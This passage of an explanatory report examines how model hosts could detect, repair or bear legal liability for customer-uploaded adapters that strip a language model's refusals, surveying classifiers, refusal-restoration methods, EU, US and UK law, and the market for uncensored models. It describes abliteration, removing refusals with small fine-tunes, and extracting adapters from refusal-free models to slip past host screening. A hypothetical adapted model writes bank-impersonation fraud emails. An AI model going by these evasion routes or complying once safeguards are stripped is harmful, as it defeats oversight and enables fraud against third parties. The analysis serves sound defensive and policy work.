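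At 16 bits per weight, the classifier also needs about 16 GB of memory. In the earlier example of fifty customers sharing one GPU, loading the classifier on that GPU would reduce the space for the KV cache from 60 GB to 44 GB. A host could instead put the classifier on a separate GPU and share it among many servers.

Checking answers can also delay them. Most chat services show text as the model writes it, but a host that wants to block harmful answers completely has to hold each answer back until the check is finished. Checking every hundred tokens or so would shorten the wait but would let the beginning of some harmful answers through.

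### Watching an account over time

A host can learn more from a pattern over many requests than from any one of them. Suppose two accounts each send 1,000 requests, and the host checks them with a classifier that has Llama Guard's error rates in *Safety-Flag*. The first account sends only harmless requests, and the classifier flags about 48. The second sends 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the classifier flags about 109. A single flag is unreliable, but chance alone would rarely move the first account's total by more than about 15, so the difference between the accounts is clear.

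False alarms are not spread evenly across customers, although that calculation assumes they are. A crime novelist or a poisons helpline would trigger the classifier far more often than a tutoring company, even if all their requests were innocent. A high total is a reason to review an account, but suspending it automatically would punish people for their line of work. A change in one customer's total may be more useful, for example if a tutoring company's flags suddenly triple after it uploads a new adapter.

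The host can also use live traffic to keep testing for refusals. Whenever the classifier flags a request, the host can record whether the adapted model refused or answered. If it answers nearly every flagged request while the base model refuses most of the same ones, the adapter has probably removed refusals. This could catch an adapter that passed the upload test, because real users send prompts that the test didn't include.

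A customer can build a product on the adapted model, so one account may represent thousands of people. A host that saw only the account's combined traffic might suspend the whole product because of one end user. The host could ask customers to tag each request with an anonymous code for the end user who sent it, which would let the host distinguish one abusive user from a service built for abuse.

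Under zero data retention, a host loses much of what it could learn from traffic, because it keeps no text to review later. It can't have a person check whether a flag was right, show the customer what went wrong, or recheck past traffic after improving the classifier. Patterns that emerge slowly across many conversations also become harder to detect.

The host could still keep a running count of flags for each account without storing any text, if its privacy terms allow it. The host could use the count to notice a change, but not to distinguish the novelist from the fraud service. For that, it would have to ask the customer for an explanation or for permission to keep some of the traffic temporarily.

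### Restoring refusals

Some researchers propose repairing the fine-tuned model instead of blocking it. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, published a method in November 2026 called SPECTRA. It needs no training. It finds the refusal direction in the base model, then strengthens that direction in up to two matrices of one layer of the fine-tuned model:

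W″ = W′ + s d dᵀ P W′

- W′ is a matrix of the fine-tuned model, and W″ is the repaired version.
- d is the base model's refusal direction, a list of numbers with length 1.
- P keeps only the parts of the matrix's output that are most active on harmful prompts.
- s sets the strength of the repair.

Suppose s is 0.1. If a harmful prompt produces an output with a component of 5 along the refusal direction, the repair adds 0.5 to that component, compared with 0.02 for a harmless prompt whose component is 0.2. The repair therefore has the most effect on prompts that the model should refuse.

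Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five public medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The share of harmful financial requests that a financial version of Gemma 2 complied with fell from 72% to 7%. For a financial version of Llama 2, it fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for five other methods. The researchers had to choose the strength and one other setting separately for each model, which would be a burden for a host with thousands of adapters.

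SPECTRA would fit a multi-adapter server well. The product of d and dᵀPW′ has rank one, so a host could store the repair in the adapter file by adding one column to B and one row to A. Other customers would keep using the same base weights.

None of the five models had been deliberately trained to stop refusing, and the formula suggests that SPECTRA could fail on the adapters that worry hosts most. SPECTRA multiplies whatever refusal signal the matrix still produces. Abliteration deletes that signal, and because the repair adds 0.1 times the component along d, it adds nothing when that component is zero. A host would have to undo the deletion instead, for example by removing the adapter's own change along d. The repair by Lee and colleagues did work on adapters that had removed refusals, though not reliably.

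SafeLoRA, an older method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, compares an adapter's change with the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. Where the two point in different directions, it keeps only the part of the adapter's change that matches the safety-training difference. For Llama 3.1 8B with a GSM8K adapter, the safest setting reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 68% to 50%. Another setting reduced harmful answers to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. A host without the customer's own test questions would have trouble choosing a setting.

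Asif and Mohammadi Amiri propose RefusalGuard, a training method that protects a model's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way on ten harmful examples complied with 2% or fewer of the harmful test prompts, compared with 69% to 75% after ordinary LoRA training. A company that trains models for its customers could offer such a method, but it can't help a host that receives a finished adapter.

The strongest objection to all these repairs is that the customer no longer gets the model it uploaded. A hospital supplier may have spent weeks testing one exact set of weights, and those results don't automatically apply to an edited version. Average scores can hide changes on individual tests. After SPECTRA, the financial version of Gemma fell from 91% to 86% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On a test of whether a model keeps following earlier instructions in a conversation, its score fell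 from 29% to 13%, while the medical version's rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues caution against reading much into the conversation scores because all the models did poorly on that test, but a customer would still want to know about the changes.

A host that edits adapters should therefore tell the customer, provide the edited file for testing, and let the customer withdraw the adapter instead of accepting the edit. Repair works best for accidental damage, where the customer wants the refusals back. A customer who removed them on purpose will reject the repair, and the host must then either serve the original adapter behind a classifier or refuse to serve it.

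## Who is legally responsible when a hosted adapter causes harm?

The person who asks for unlawful material and uses it is the easiest to hold responsible. A host that didn't know about the misuse has a good chance of avoiding liability in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, because many of the rules depend on knowledge or intent. But lawmakers designed the main protections for online services around content that users store and share. No court appears to have decided whether those protections cover text that a host's machines generate with a customer's adapter.

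Suppose an American host serves Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A small firm downloads a fiction-writing adapter that a stranger published, doesn't notice that it also removes the model's refusals, and uploads it to the host to run a writing app. The firm sells the app in the EU, the US and the UK. A subscriber uses it to write emails impersonating a real bank, and one recipient loses €20,000.

The subscriber has committed fraud, but the recipient may never find out who the subscriber was. The recipient might then try to recover the money from the adapter's author, the firm, Meta or the host. An indemnity in the host's contract could settle whether the host or the firm pays, but it wouldn't limit the recipient's claim.

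### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as Llama, from an AI system, such as an app built on it. The provider of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

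Meta is therefore the provider of Llama, and the firm is the provider of the writing app. A company that used the app to write its newsletters would be a deployer.

The host isn't Llama's provider either, although its position is less obvious because it sells API access, and a company can place a model on the market through an API. In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of placing on the market as the *first* making available in the EU. Meta had already released Llama there, and the host didn't develop it.

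According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps the duties for a model unless it explicitly excludes the EU market. If the developer has excluded that market, a company that brings the model into the EU as part of its own product might take on those duties.

### Why an adapter doesn't make anyone a model provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The usual estimate of training compute is

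C ≈ 6ND

- C is the number of arithmetic operations.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training.
- The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures are:

| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
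| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that, the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Tuning on a customer's data | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The tuning uses 1/500,000 of the threshold compute. LoRA training uses less compute, roughly four operations per parameter instead of six, because it doesn't compute updates for the frozen base weights. Even 2,000 adapters together would use less than half a percent of the threshold.

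Removing refusals can take far less training than this. Training five times on ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each means processing 25,000 tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Abliteration needs no training. If the host merges the adapter into the base model, the merge also adds very little computation.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The lower substitute threshold is about 70,000 times the compute used to train the adapter in the example.

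The compute test measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. According to Freshfields, the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals from a very powerful model changes its systemic risk, even if the change took little compute. The argument is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained with about a fourteenth of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

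The compute test has the advantage of giving small developers a clear answer. The duties it triggers would also do little about missing refusals. A modifier of an ordinary model who crossed the threshold would have to document the modification and its training data and have a copyright policy. If the model posed systemic risk, the modifier would also take on all the safety duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

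The guidelines don't bind the courts. The European Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. No court appears to have decided whether a small modification that removes safeguards can make someone a provider.

### The duties that remain for the customer and the host

The firm is the provider of an AI system, so since August 2026 it has had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It would have many more duties if it adapted the app for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing between job applicants. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, reports that the regulation delayed these duties by 16 months for the listed high-risk uses, from August 2026 to December 2027.

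The host has few duties under the AI Act in this example. If a customer's product were high-risk, the host might have to agree in writing to give the customer the information and technical help needed to comply. A host that put the adapter into a chat app under its own brand would become the provider of that app.

The July 2026 regulation also added two prohibited practices, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) links the bans to the generation of non-consensual intimate material, such as sexual deepfakes. The bans matter more to hosts of image models than to hosts of text models.

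Meta still has the ordinary duties for the base model, including maintaining a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Because it released Llama 3.1 before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of newer models since 2 August 2026. Regulators enforce the Act through fines, which do not compensate the defrauded recipient.

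### The hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals more directly with a company's liability for other people's content. Under Article 6, a service that stores information provided by a customer isn't liable for it as long as the service doesn't have actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the service must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it.

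The Act imposes no general duty on a host to monitor what it stores or look for illegal activity. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose the exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. A host can therefore screen adapters, but it may have to act on what it finds.

Hosting services must also let anyone report illegal content. If the bank traced the emails to the host, the procedure would be:

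1. The bank explains why the material is illegal, says exactly where it is, gives its contact details, and confirms that it believes the report is accurate.
2. The host acknowledges the report.
3. The host considers it promptly and carefully. If a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the report gives it actual knowledge.
4. The host tells the bank what it has decided. If it restricts the firm's content or account, it generally has to give the firm its reasons.

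A separate rule requires the host to alert the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

This procedure fits a stored web page better than a generated email. The bank has a copy of the email, but there may be no copy on the host's machines and no address to report. The bank would probably have to report the app, and the firm would have to tell the bank which host runs the model. Even then, the host would learn only that one subscriber had misused an adapter. That doesn't make the adapter illegal, since a novelist could be using an identical file lawfully.

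### Does generating an answer count as storing information?

The exemption fits the adapter file well because the firm provided the file and the host stores it at the firm's request. It is harder to say whether the exemption also covers the emails that the adapted model generated.

The case against exempting the host is that nobody provided the emails to it. The subscriber supplied a prompt, the firm supplied an adapter, and the host's machines generated new text. Under zero data retention, the host may not have stored that text after delivering it. An exemption for storing customers' information seems ill-suited to a company that generates text and charges by the token.

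The host could reply that the adapter and the prompt determined what the emails said, and that the host itself made no editorial choice and ran the same automatic process for every customer. The DSA's introductory text lists cloud computing among the services that can count as hosting, and cloud customers routinely run programs that create new text. It would be odd if a cloud company lost the exemption whenever a customer's program generated a document.

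This reply is stronger for a dedicated deployment running the customer's own model, which closely resembles renting a server, than for serverless inference, where the host chooses the base model, keeps it running and sells its output.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice said that a marketplace could lose the hosting exemption if it played an active role, such as helping sellers promote their offers, that gave it knowledge of, or control over, their data. A host that loads whatever customers upload is more neutral than such a marketplace, but it also generates the answer, which is more than storing a listing. No court appears to have decided how the exemption applies to a customer's adapter running on a host's base model.

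The DSA has additional rules for platforms that share users' content with the public, and these may apply to a host that publishes customers' adapters, as Fireworks AI apparently can in its catalogue. The duties include running a complaints system and suspending people who often post clearly illegal material, though small companies are generally exempt.

Losing the exemption wouldn't make the host automatically liable. The recipient would still need a claim under national law, for example that the host's carelessness caused the loss.

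### Section 230 and text written by a model

In the United States, the host's first defence would probably be Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Unlike the EU's exemption, it doesn't generally depend on whether the service knew about the content.

Section 230 protects a host only against claims over information that someone else provided. The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a host that is partly responsible for creating the emails isn't protected against a claim over them.

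The host could rely on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court distinguished neutral tools from features that materially contribute to what makes content unlawful. The subscriber asked for a fraudulent email, and the firm chose the adapter that made the model comply. The host only ran the computation, as it would have for any request.

The objection is that the host's machines generated these emails, whereas a search engine or message board shows text that somebody else wrote. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect content that AI generates. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, have also said that it shouldn't cover generative AI, but neither their view nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

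No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over text its machines generate, including text from a customer's adapter. Hosts have a somewhat better argument for this protection than companies that run their own chatbots, because the host trained neither the model nor the adapter. The argument weakens if the host saw the adapter fail a refusal test and ran it anyway, since a court might then see the host as contributing to the harmful answers.

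Section 230 never protects a host from federal criminal charges, and it doesn't limit federal copyright claims.

### Helping somebody else break the law

Without Section 230, the recipient would still have to show that the host did something wrong. The recipient could claim, for example, that the host aided and abetted the subscriber's fraud.

The Supreme Court made such claims hard to win in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies knew the Islamic State group used their services and did too little to stop it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that liability requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and that offering a service to the general public, including some terrorists, isn't enough.

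*Taamneh* concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, so it doesn't control every fraud claim under state law. Its reasoning still helps a host with thousands of customers and no special relationship with the fraudster. It helps less if the host receives good evidence that one app is sending scam emails, reviews it, and keeps the app running because it pays well. The claim would then concern a particular fraud that the host knew about.

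The Court went further on copyright in March 2026, when it held that contributory liability requires intent (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The music company Sony had sued Cox, an internet provider, over subscribers who shared songs illegally. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*).

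A provider isn't contributorily liable for copyright infringement merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing, according to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that Cox's service wasn't tailored to infringement because internet access has substantial lawful uses.

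Suppose the firm had uploaded an adapter that reproduced a living novelist's books. Under *Cox*, the host could point out that most of its adapters have nothing to do with copying. The novelist might answer that this adapter was useful for little else and that the host was selling access to it. Courts haven't settled whether to judge the host's whole service or only its service for the one adapter. A host that advertised the adapter as a way to get free novels would face a much greater risk of liability, because the advertising could count as encouraging infringement.

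The decision leaves some uncertainty even about copyright. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that all the justices agreed on the result, but that Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that other forms of secondary liability should remain available. *Cox* also concerned a company's responsibility for copies that other people made, whereas the novelist could argue that the host made the copies itself. But some courts have held that the person who orders a copy from an automatic system is the one who makes it, which would favour the host.

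Federal criminal law also usually requires more than carelessness. To convict the host of aiding the subscriber's fraud, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant to help the fraud succeed.

### Is the adapted model a defective product?

A claim for a defective product can succeed without proof that the seller knew about the danger, but it usually requires an injury or property damage, so the recipient's €20,000 loss probably wouldn't qualify. Suppose instead that the writing app suggests a dangerous drug dose to a user, which the original Llama would have declined to do, and the user is badly hurt.

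The best-known American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

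The ruling matters directly to hosts because the judge let claims continue against Google, which the mother accused of supplying a component of the product and aiding the harm. Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a sound component isn't responsible for someone else's product unless it substantially participates in integrating the component into that product.

The host in the example supplied a base model whose refusals worked and ran an adapter that the firm had chosen. The firm sold the finished app and could have tested it, so it is the more obvious defendant. A host that helped choose the adapter and design the app would face more legal risk. The injured user could also claim that the host was negligent, for instance because it skipped a refusal test that costs less than a dollar. A court would first have to decide whether the host owed a duty of care to a stranger who used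 its customer's app.

These questions remain open after *Garcia* because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial or ruling on appeal. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a model is defective because it lacks refusals.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would apply to the firm that uploaded the adapter and possibly to the host, though both could still argue that they weren't careless or didn't cause the injury.

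The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as the manufacturer of the modified version.

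The directive could therefore make the firm liable, and perhaps the host as the maker of a component. The adapter's author may be exempt if they published it as free and open source software outside any business. The directive covers death, injury, damage to a consumer's property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so the defrauded recipient couldn't claim under it.

### Reporting child sexual abuse material in the United States

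US law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The duty applies to companies that offer electronic communication or "remote computing" services to the public. Remote computing includes processing as well as storage, so an inference host is probably covered even if it doesn't store any answers.

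The duty to report begins when the company has actual knowledge of facts that show an apparent offence. The company doesn't have to search for such material. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

Federal law defines child pornography as visual material, so the definition doesn't cover a story written by a language model, although obscenity laws may. A text host is more likely to encounter reportable material in what users send. If a subscriber attaches an abuse image to a request for a model that can read pictures, and an employee of the host sees it while checking a classifier's alert, the host has to report it. It is less clear whether an alert that nobody has read gives the host actual knowledge of the image.

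A host with zero data retention needs an exception for these cases, because it must preserve the contents of a report for a year after making it, and it can't do that if its systems have already deleted the material.

### State frontier-AI laws mostly miss hosts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of that compute. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on large developers.

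A company that only runs other people's models isn't a developer under either law. A host that also trains its own very large models could be one, but its duties would concern those models. California counts fine-tuning by the developer towards a model's total training compute, so it is somewhat unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model counts as a developer. A customer's adapter adds almost nothing to that total, and a host that only runs the adapter hasn't trained anything.

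Other state laws may also apply to the customer. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people sue over some violations. If the firm's fiction app let readers form a continuing relationship with a character, the firm would have to check whether that law applied. If it did, an adapter that weakened the model's responses to a user in crisis could put the firm in breach.

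### The UK offence on image generators

The UK has created an offence aimed at tools for making child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images or facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

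The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence in section 72 didn't take effect then. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, most provisions start on a date the government sets. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only certain provisions started on 29 June. In late August the official online text still listed section 72 as not in force, and no start date appears to have been announced.

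A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. An adapter is electronic information, and access to the adapted model is a service, so the wording can cover both. But the tool must be made or adapted for abuse images. An ordinary adapter that removes a text model's refusals doesn't meet that requirement, even if somebody could misuse it. An adapter trained to write prompts that make an image generator produce such images might count as facilitating their creation.

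The government says in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* that it is targeting offenders who optimize models for this purpose and that the offence won't criminalize AI developers. The factsheet doesn't discuss companies that run an offender's adapter. For them, the result could depend on what exactly they do with it:

| What the host does | Possible protection | When the protection fails |
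|---|---|---|
| Stores the adapter file | An exemption for internet services that store users' information | The host knew what it was when the user provided it, or didn't act promptly after finding out |
| Runs the adapter for customers | A defence for suppliers who didn't know what the tool was | The host can't prove that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect |
| Merges the adapter into a base model | No specific protection for making or adapting a tool without knowledge | A court decides that merging amounts to adapting a tool for creating abuse images |

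The storage exemption is more generous than the defence for suppliers, because it depends on what the host actually knew. To use the defence, the host must also prove that it had no cause to suspect. An explicit adapter name or model card could defeat that defence even if no employee had read it. A host that merged an adapter without knowing its purpose could argue that it hadn't adapted anything *for* creating abuse images, but no court has considered the point.

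The Act protects people who do what would otherwise be the offence in order to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This protection could help a host that keeps a suspicious adapter while investigating it. It doesn't clearly allow the host to generate abuse images as a test, because creating them is an offence under older laws. The factsheet describes a separate power that would let the government authorize organizations to possess and test such models.

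Managers may be personally liable too. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is also guilty. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a wider rule in the Act that makes a company responsible for crimes a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority.

Section 77 makes it a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to run an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. According to the factsheet, a service provider who had no knowledge or intention wouldn't be criminally responsible. This offence was also listed as not yet in force in August.

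Related UK offences cover tools that make fake intimate images, so a company that hosts only text models has little reason to expect a charge. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

### Who is exposed under each rule

The table applies the rules to the firm's writing app, or to the variations described above where the bank emails wouldn't trigger a rule.

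| Rule | Who is most exposed | Knowledge or intent required | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models | Meta | None | Whether a tiny modification that removes safeguards can make someone a provider |
| EU AI Act, duties for systems | The firm | None | Whether a host that runs a customer's adapter has any duties of its own |
| EU Digital Services Act | The host, if it loses the exemption | Actual knowledge of illegality; for damages, awareness of facts that make it apparent | Whether an answer from a hosted adapter counts as a customer's stored information |
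| EU product liability, new directive | The firm; perhaps the host | None | Whether missing refusals are a defect |
| US Section 230 | The host, if the protection doesn't apply | Generally irrelevant; the issue is who created the text | Whether the protection covers text from a hosted adapter |
| US aiding and abetting | The host or firm, if it took a culpable part | Conscious participation in the wrongdoing | How much a host must know about one customer |
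| US contributory copyright liability | A host that encouraged copying or tailored its service to it | Intent | Whether to judge the whole service or one adapter |
| US product liability | The firm; perhaps the host as a component supplier | None for strict liability; lack of reasonable care for negligence | Whether missing refusals are a defect, and what care a host owes |
| US duty to report CSAM | The host; probably the firm | Actual knowledge | Whether an unread automatic alert is enough |
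| California and New York frontier-AI laws | Developers of very large models | None for the basic duties | Whether tuning someone else's very large model makes a company a developer |
| UK image-generator offence, apparently not yet in force | The adapter's author, the firm and the host, if the adapter was made for abuse images | A supplier must prove that it didn't know and had no cause to suspect | Whether running or merging an adapter goes beyond storing it |
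| UK facilitation offence, apparently not yet in force | Anyone who runs a service to facilitate child abuse | Intent | How it applies to an inference host |

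## Would screening by hosts matter when refusal-free models are easy to get?

Screening by hosts would probably stop few determined people, because anyone can download a refusal-free model or pay a company that openly sells access to one. It could matter more for the largest models, which few individuals can run themselves, and for products whose makers don't know that an adapter has removed the refusals. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

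### Companies that sell refusal-free models openly

Venice.ai, abliteration.ai, Featherless and Arli AI all advertise models that rarely or never refuse, so these hosts would learn nothing new from a refusal test.

Venice.ai commissioned a model from the developer of Dolphin, a family of models known for lacking refusals. In FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the developer describes the aim as the "most uncensored version" of a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. It became the default model for Venice's users. The same developer later trained it further for role-play, as Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* explains. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the threat-intelligence company 10a Labs, gives the first model's reported refusal rate as 2.2% and the price of Venice's uncensored model as $0.20 per million input tokens.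 Venice sells access to 144 models, including mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The company abliteration.ai sells access to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Its cheapest plan cost $10 a month in January 2026, according to *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*. Customers can add a policy layer, a set of rules they write for allowing, refusing, rewriting, redacting or escalating each request. In the company's examples, one rule lets a security team request attack code for an authorized test, and another blocks requests for help harassing a coworker. The layer is optional, so a fraud service could leave it off.

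Featherless runs thousands of models that other people have published. Any public model on Hugging Face with at least 100 downloads becomes available automatically if it meets the technical requirements in Featherless' *Models & Model Compatibility*. These cover file format, weight precision and architecture, much like the upload checks at other hosts. In July 2026, Featherless' catalogue listed 781 models under its "uncensored" filter (Featherless, 2026). A plan with unlimited tokens costs $25 a month.

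Arli AI calls its service "Unrestricted AI Inference" and also makes its own models. One of them, *GLM-4.6-Derestricted-v3*, is a refusal-free version of a Chinese model with 357 billion parameters.

All four companies promise not to keep prompts. They differ in who picks the models and how they run them:

| Host | Who picks the refusal-free models | Do they run as adapters on a shared base? |
|---|---|---|
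| Venice.ai | The host | No sign of it; the commissioned model is a full model |
| abliteration.ai | The host | Not documented |
| Featherless | Mostly the public, through downloads and requests; some customers add private models | No, it accepts only full models |
| Arli AI | The host | Apparently yes, at least at one time |

The evidence about Arli AI comes from an undated post by a blogger who writes as fizz, so the company may have changed its methods since. According to Arli AI's website, as quoted in the post, the company extracts a LoRA adapter from each fine-tuned model and swaps adapters as needed. To extract an adapter, a host subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest parts of the difference.

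fizz measured how much this loses, using the cosine distance between the full difference and the extracted one. A distance of 0 means that the two point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are unrelated. The distance was almost 0 for a model originally trained with LoRA. It reached about 0.3 in parts of a fully fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model, and more than 0.8 in parts of a 70-billion-parameter model made by merging others. These tests compared weights, not answers.

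Extraction should preserve a simple edit that removes refusals much better than it preserves a writing style, because even a low-rank adapter can hold all of a rank-one edit like the one by Arditi and colleagues. Arcee AI's *Use MergeKit to Extract LoRA Adapters from any Fine-Tuned Model* describes a public tool for extraction. A customer could therefore turn a published refusal-free model into an adapter of a few megabytes and upload it to an ordinary host.

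Screening mainly concerns models that customers bring, because the host may know nothing about them. Featherless lets customers on its largest plans run up to ten private models of at most 72 billion parameters each. Synthetic, a smaller host, announced a service closer to those of Weights & Biases (W&B) and Cloudflare. The service keeps customers' uploaded adapters ready on shared base models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and charges by the token. The undated announcement doesn't describe any screening.

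### How many refusal-free models exist

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them:

| GPT-5's label | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
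| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Merged model | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False search result | 5,367 |

Nobody checked a sample of these labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The study also counts repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights.

Publishers released about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of a tool that can uncensor a model with a single command.

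Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found 11,598 uncensored models. They collected 17,104 models and used each one's published description to link it to the models and datasets it came from. They then trained a neural network on examples with known labels and used it to label the rest. For instance, a model trained from an uncensored model on a toxic dataset would probably be uncensored too, even if its author didn't mention it.

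They tested 84 of the models with 55 harmful prompts each and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 models labelled as censored. Searching for phrases can miss refusals (see the earlier section on behavioural tests), so 69% may be too high.

Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had refusals to remove. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, and the ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million of those. Seven of the ten are ordinary releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, so the total is a poor measure of demand for models deliberately stripped of refusals.

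The two counts overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. Both consist mainly of full models. Lin and colleagues found 492 models whose descriptions said the author had used LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. That is 4% of all the models but 88% of the 562 whose authors stated how they had trained them. Some authors may have merged the adapter into the base model before publishing, so the number of refusal-removing adapters available for download is unknown.

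### Copies, and the limits of removing them

Refusal-free models spread as people copy them. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, and three accounts had made 52% of all the copies. One of those accounts had published 936 models. Hugging Face no longer carries its profile or models, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues looked for the models in their study on five other platforms and found 3,826 of them, or 33%. Most were on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope. The search matched authors and names, so it would have missed renamed copies.

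Most of this copying seems to serve people who run models at home. Of the 8,644 copies that Lin and colleagues identified as compressed to lower precision, 5,595 used the family of formats that home users typically choose for laptops and single graphics cards. Together AI and Cloudflare wouldn't accept such a file as an adapter, and Featherless explicitly rejects this format. A customer who wanted a hosted version would more likely start from the original, which is usually in a format that hosts accept.

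### What people build with them

Data on actual use are weaker than data on supply. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs doesn't report any human check of these labels or of the Hugging Face results, which GPT-5 sorted.

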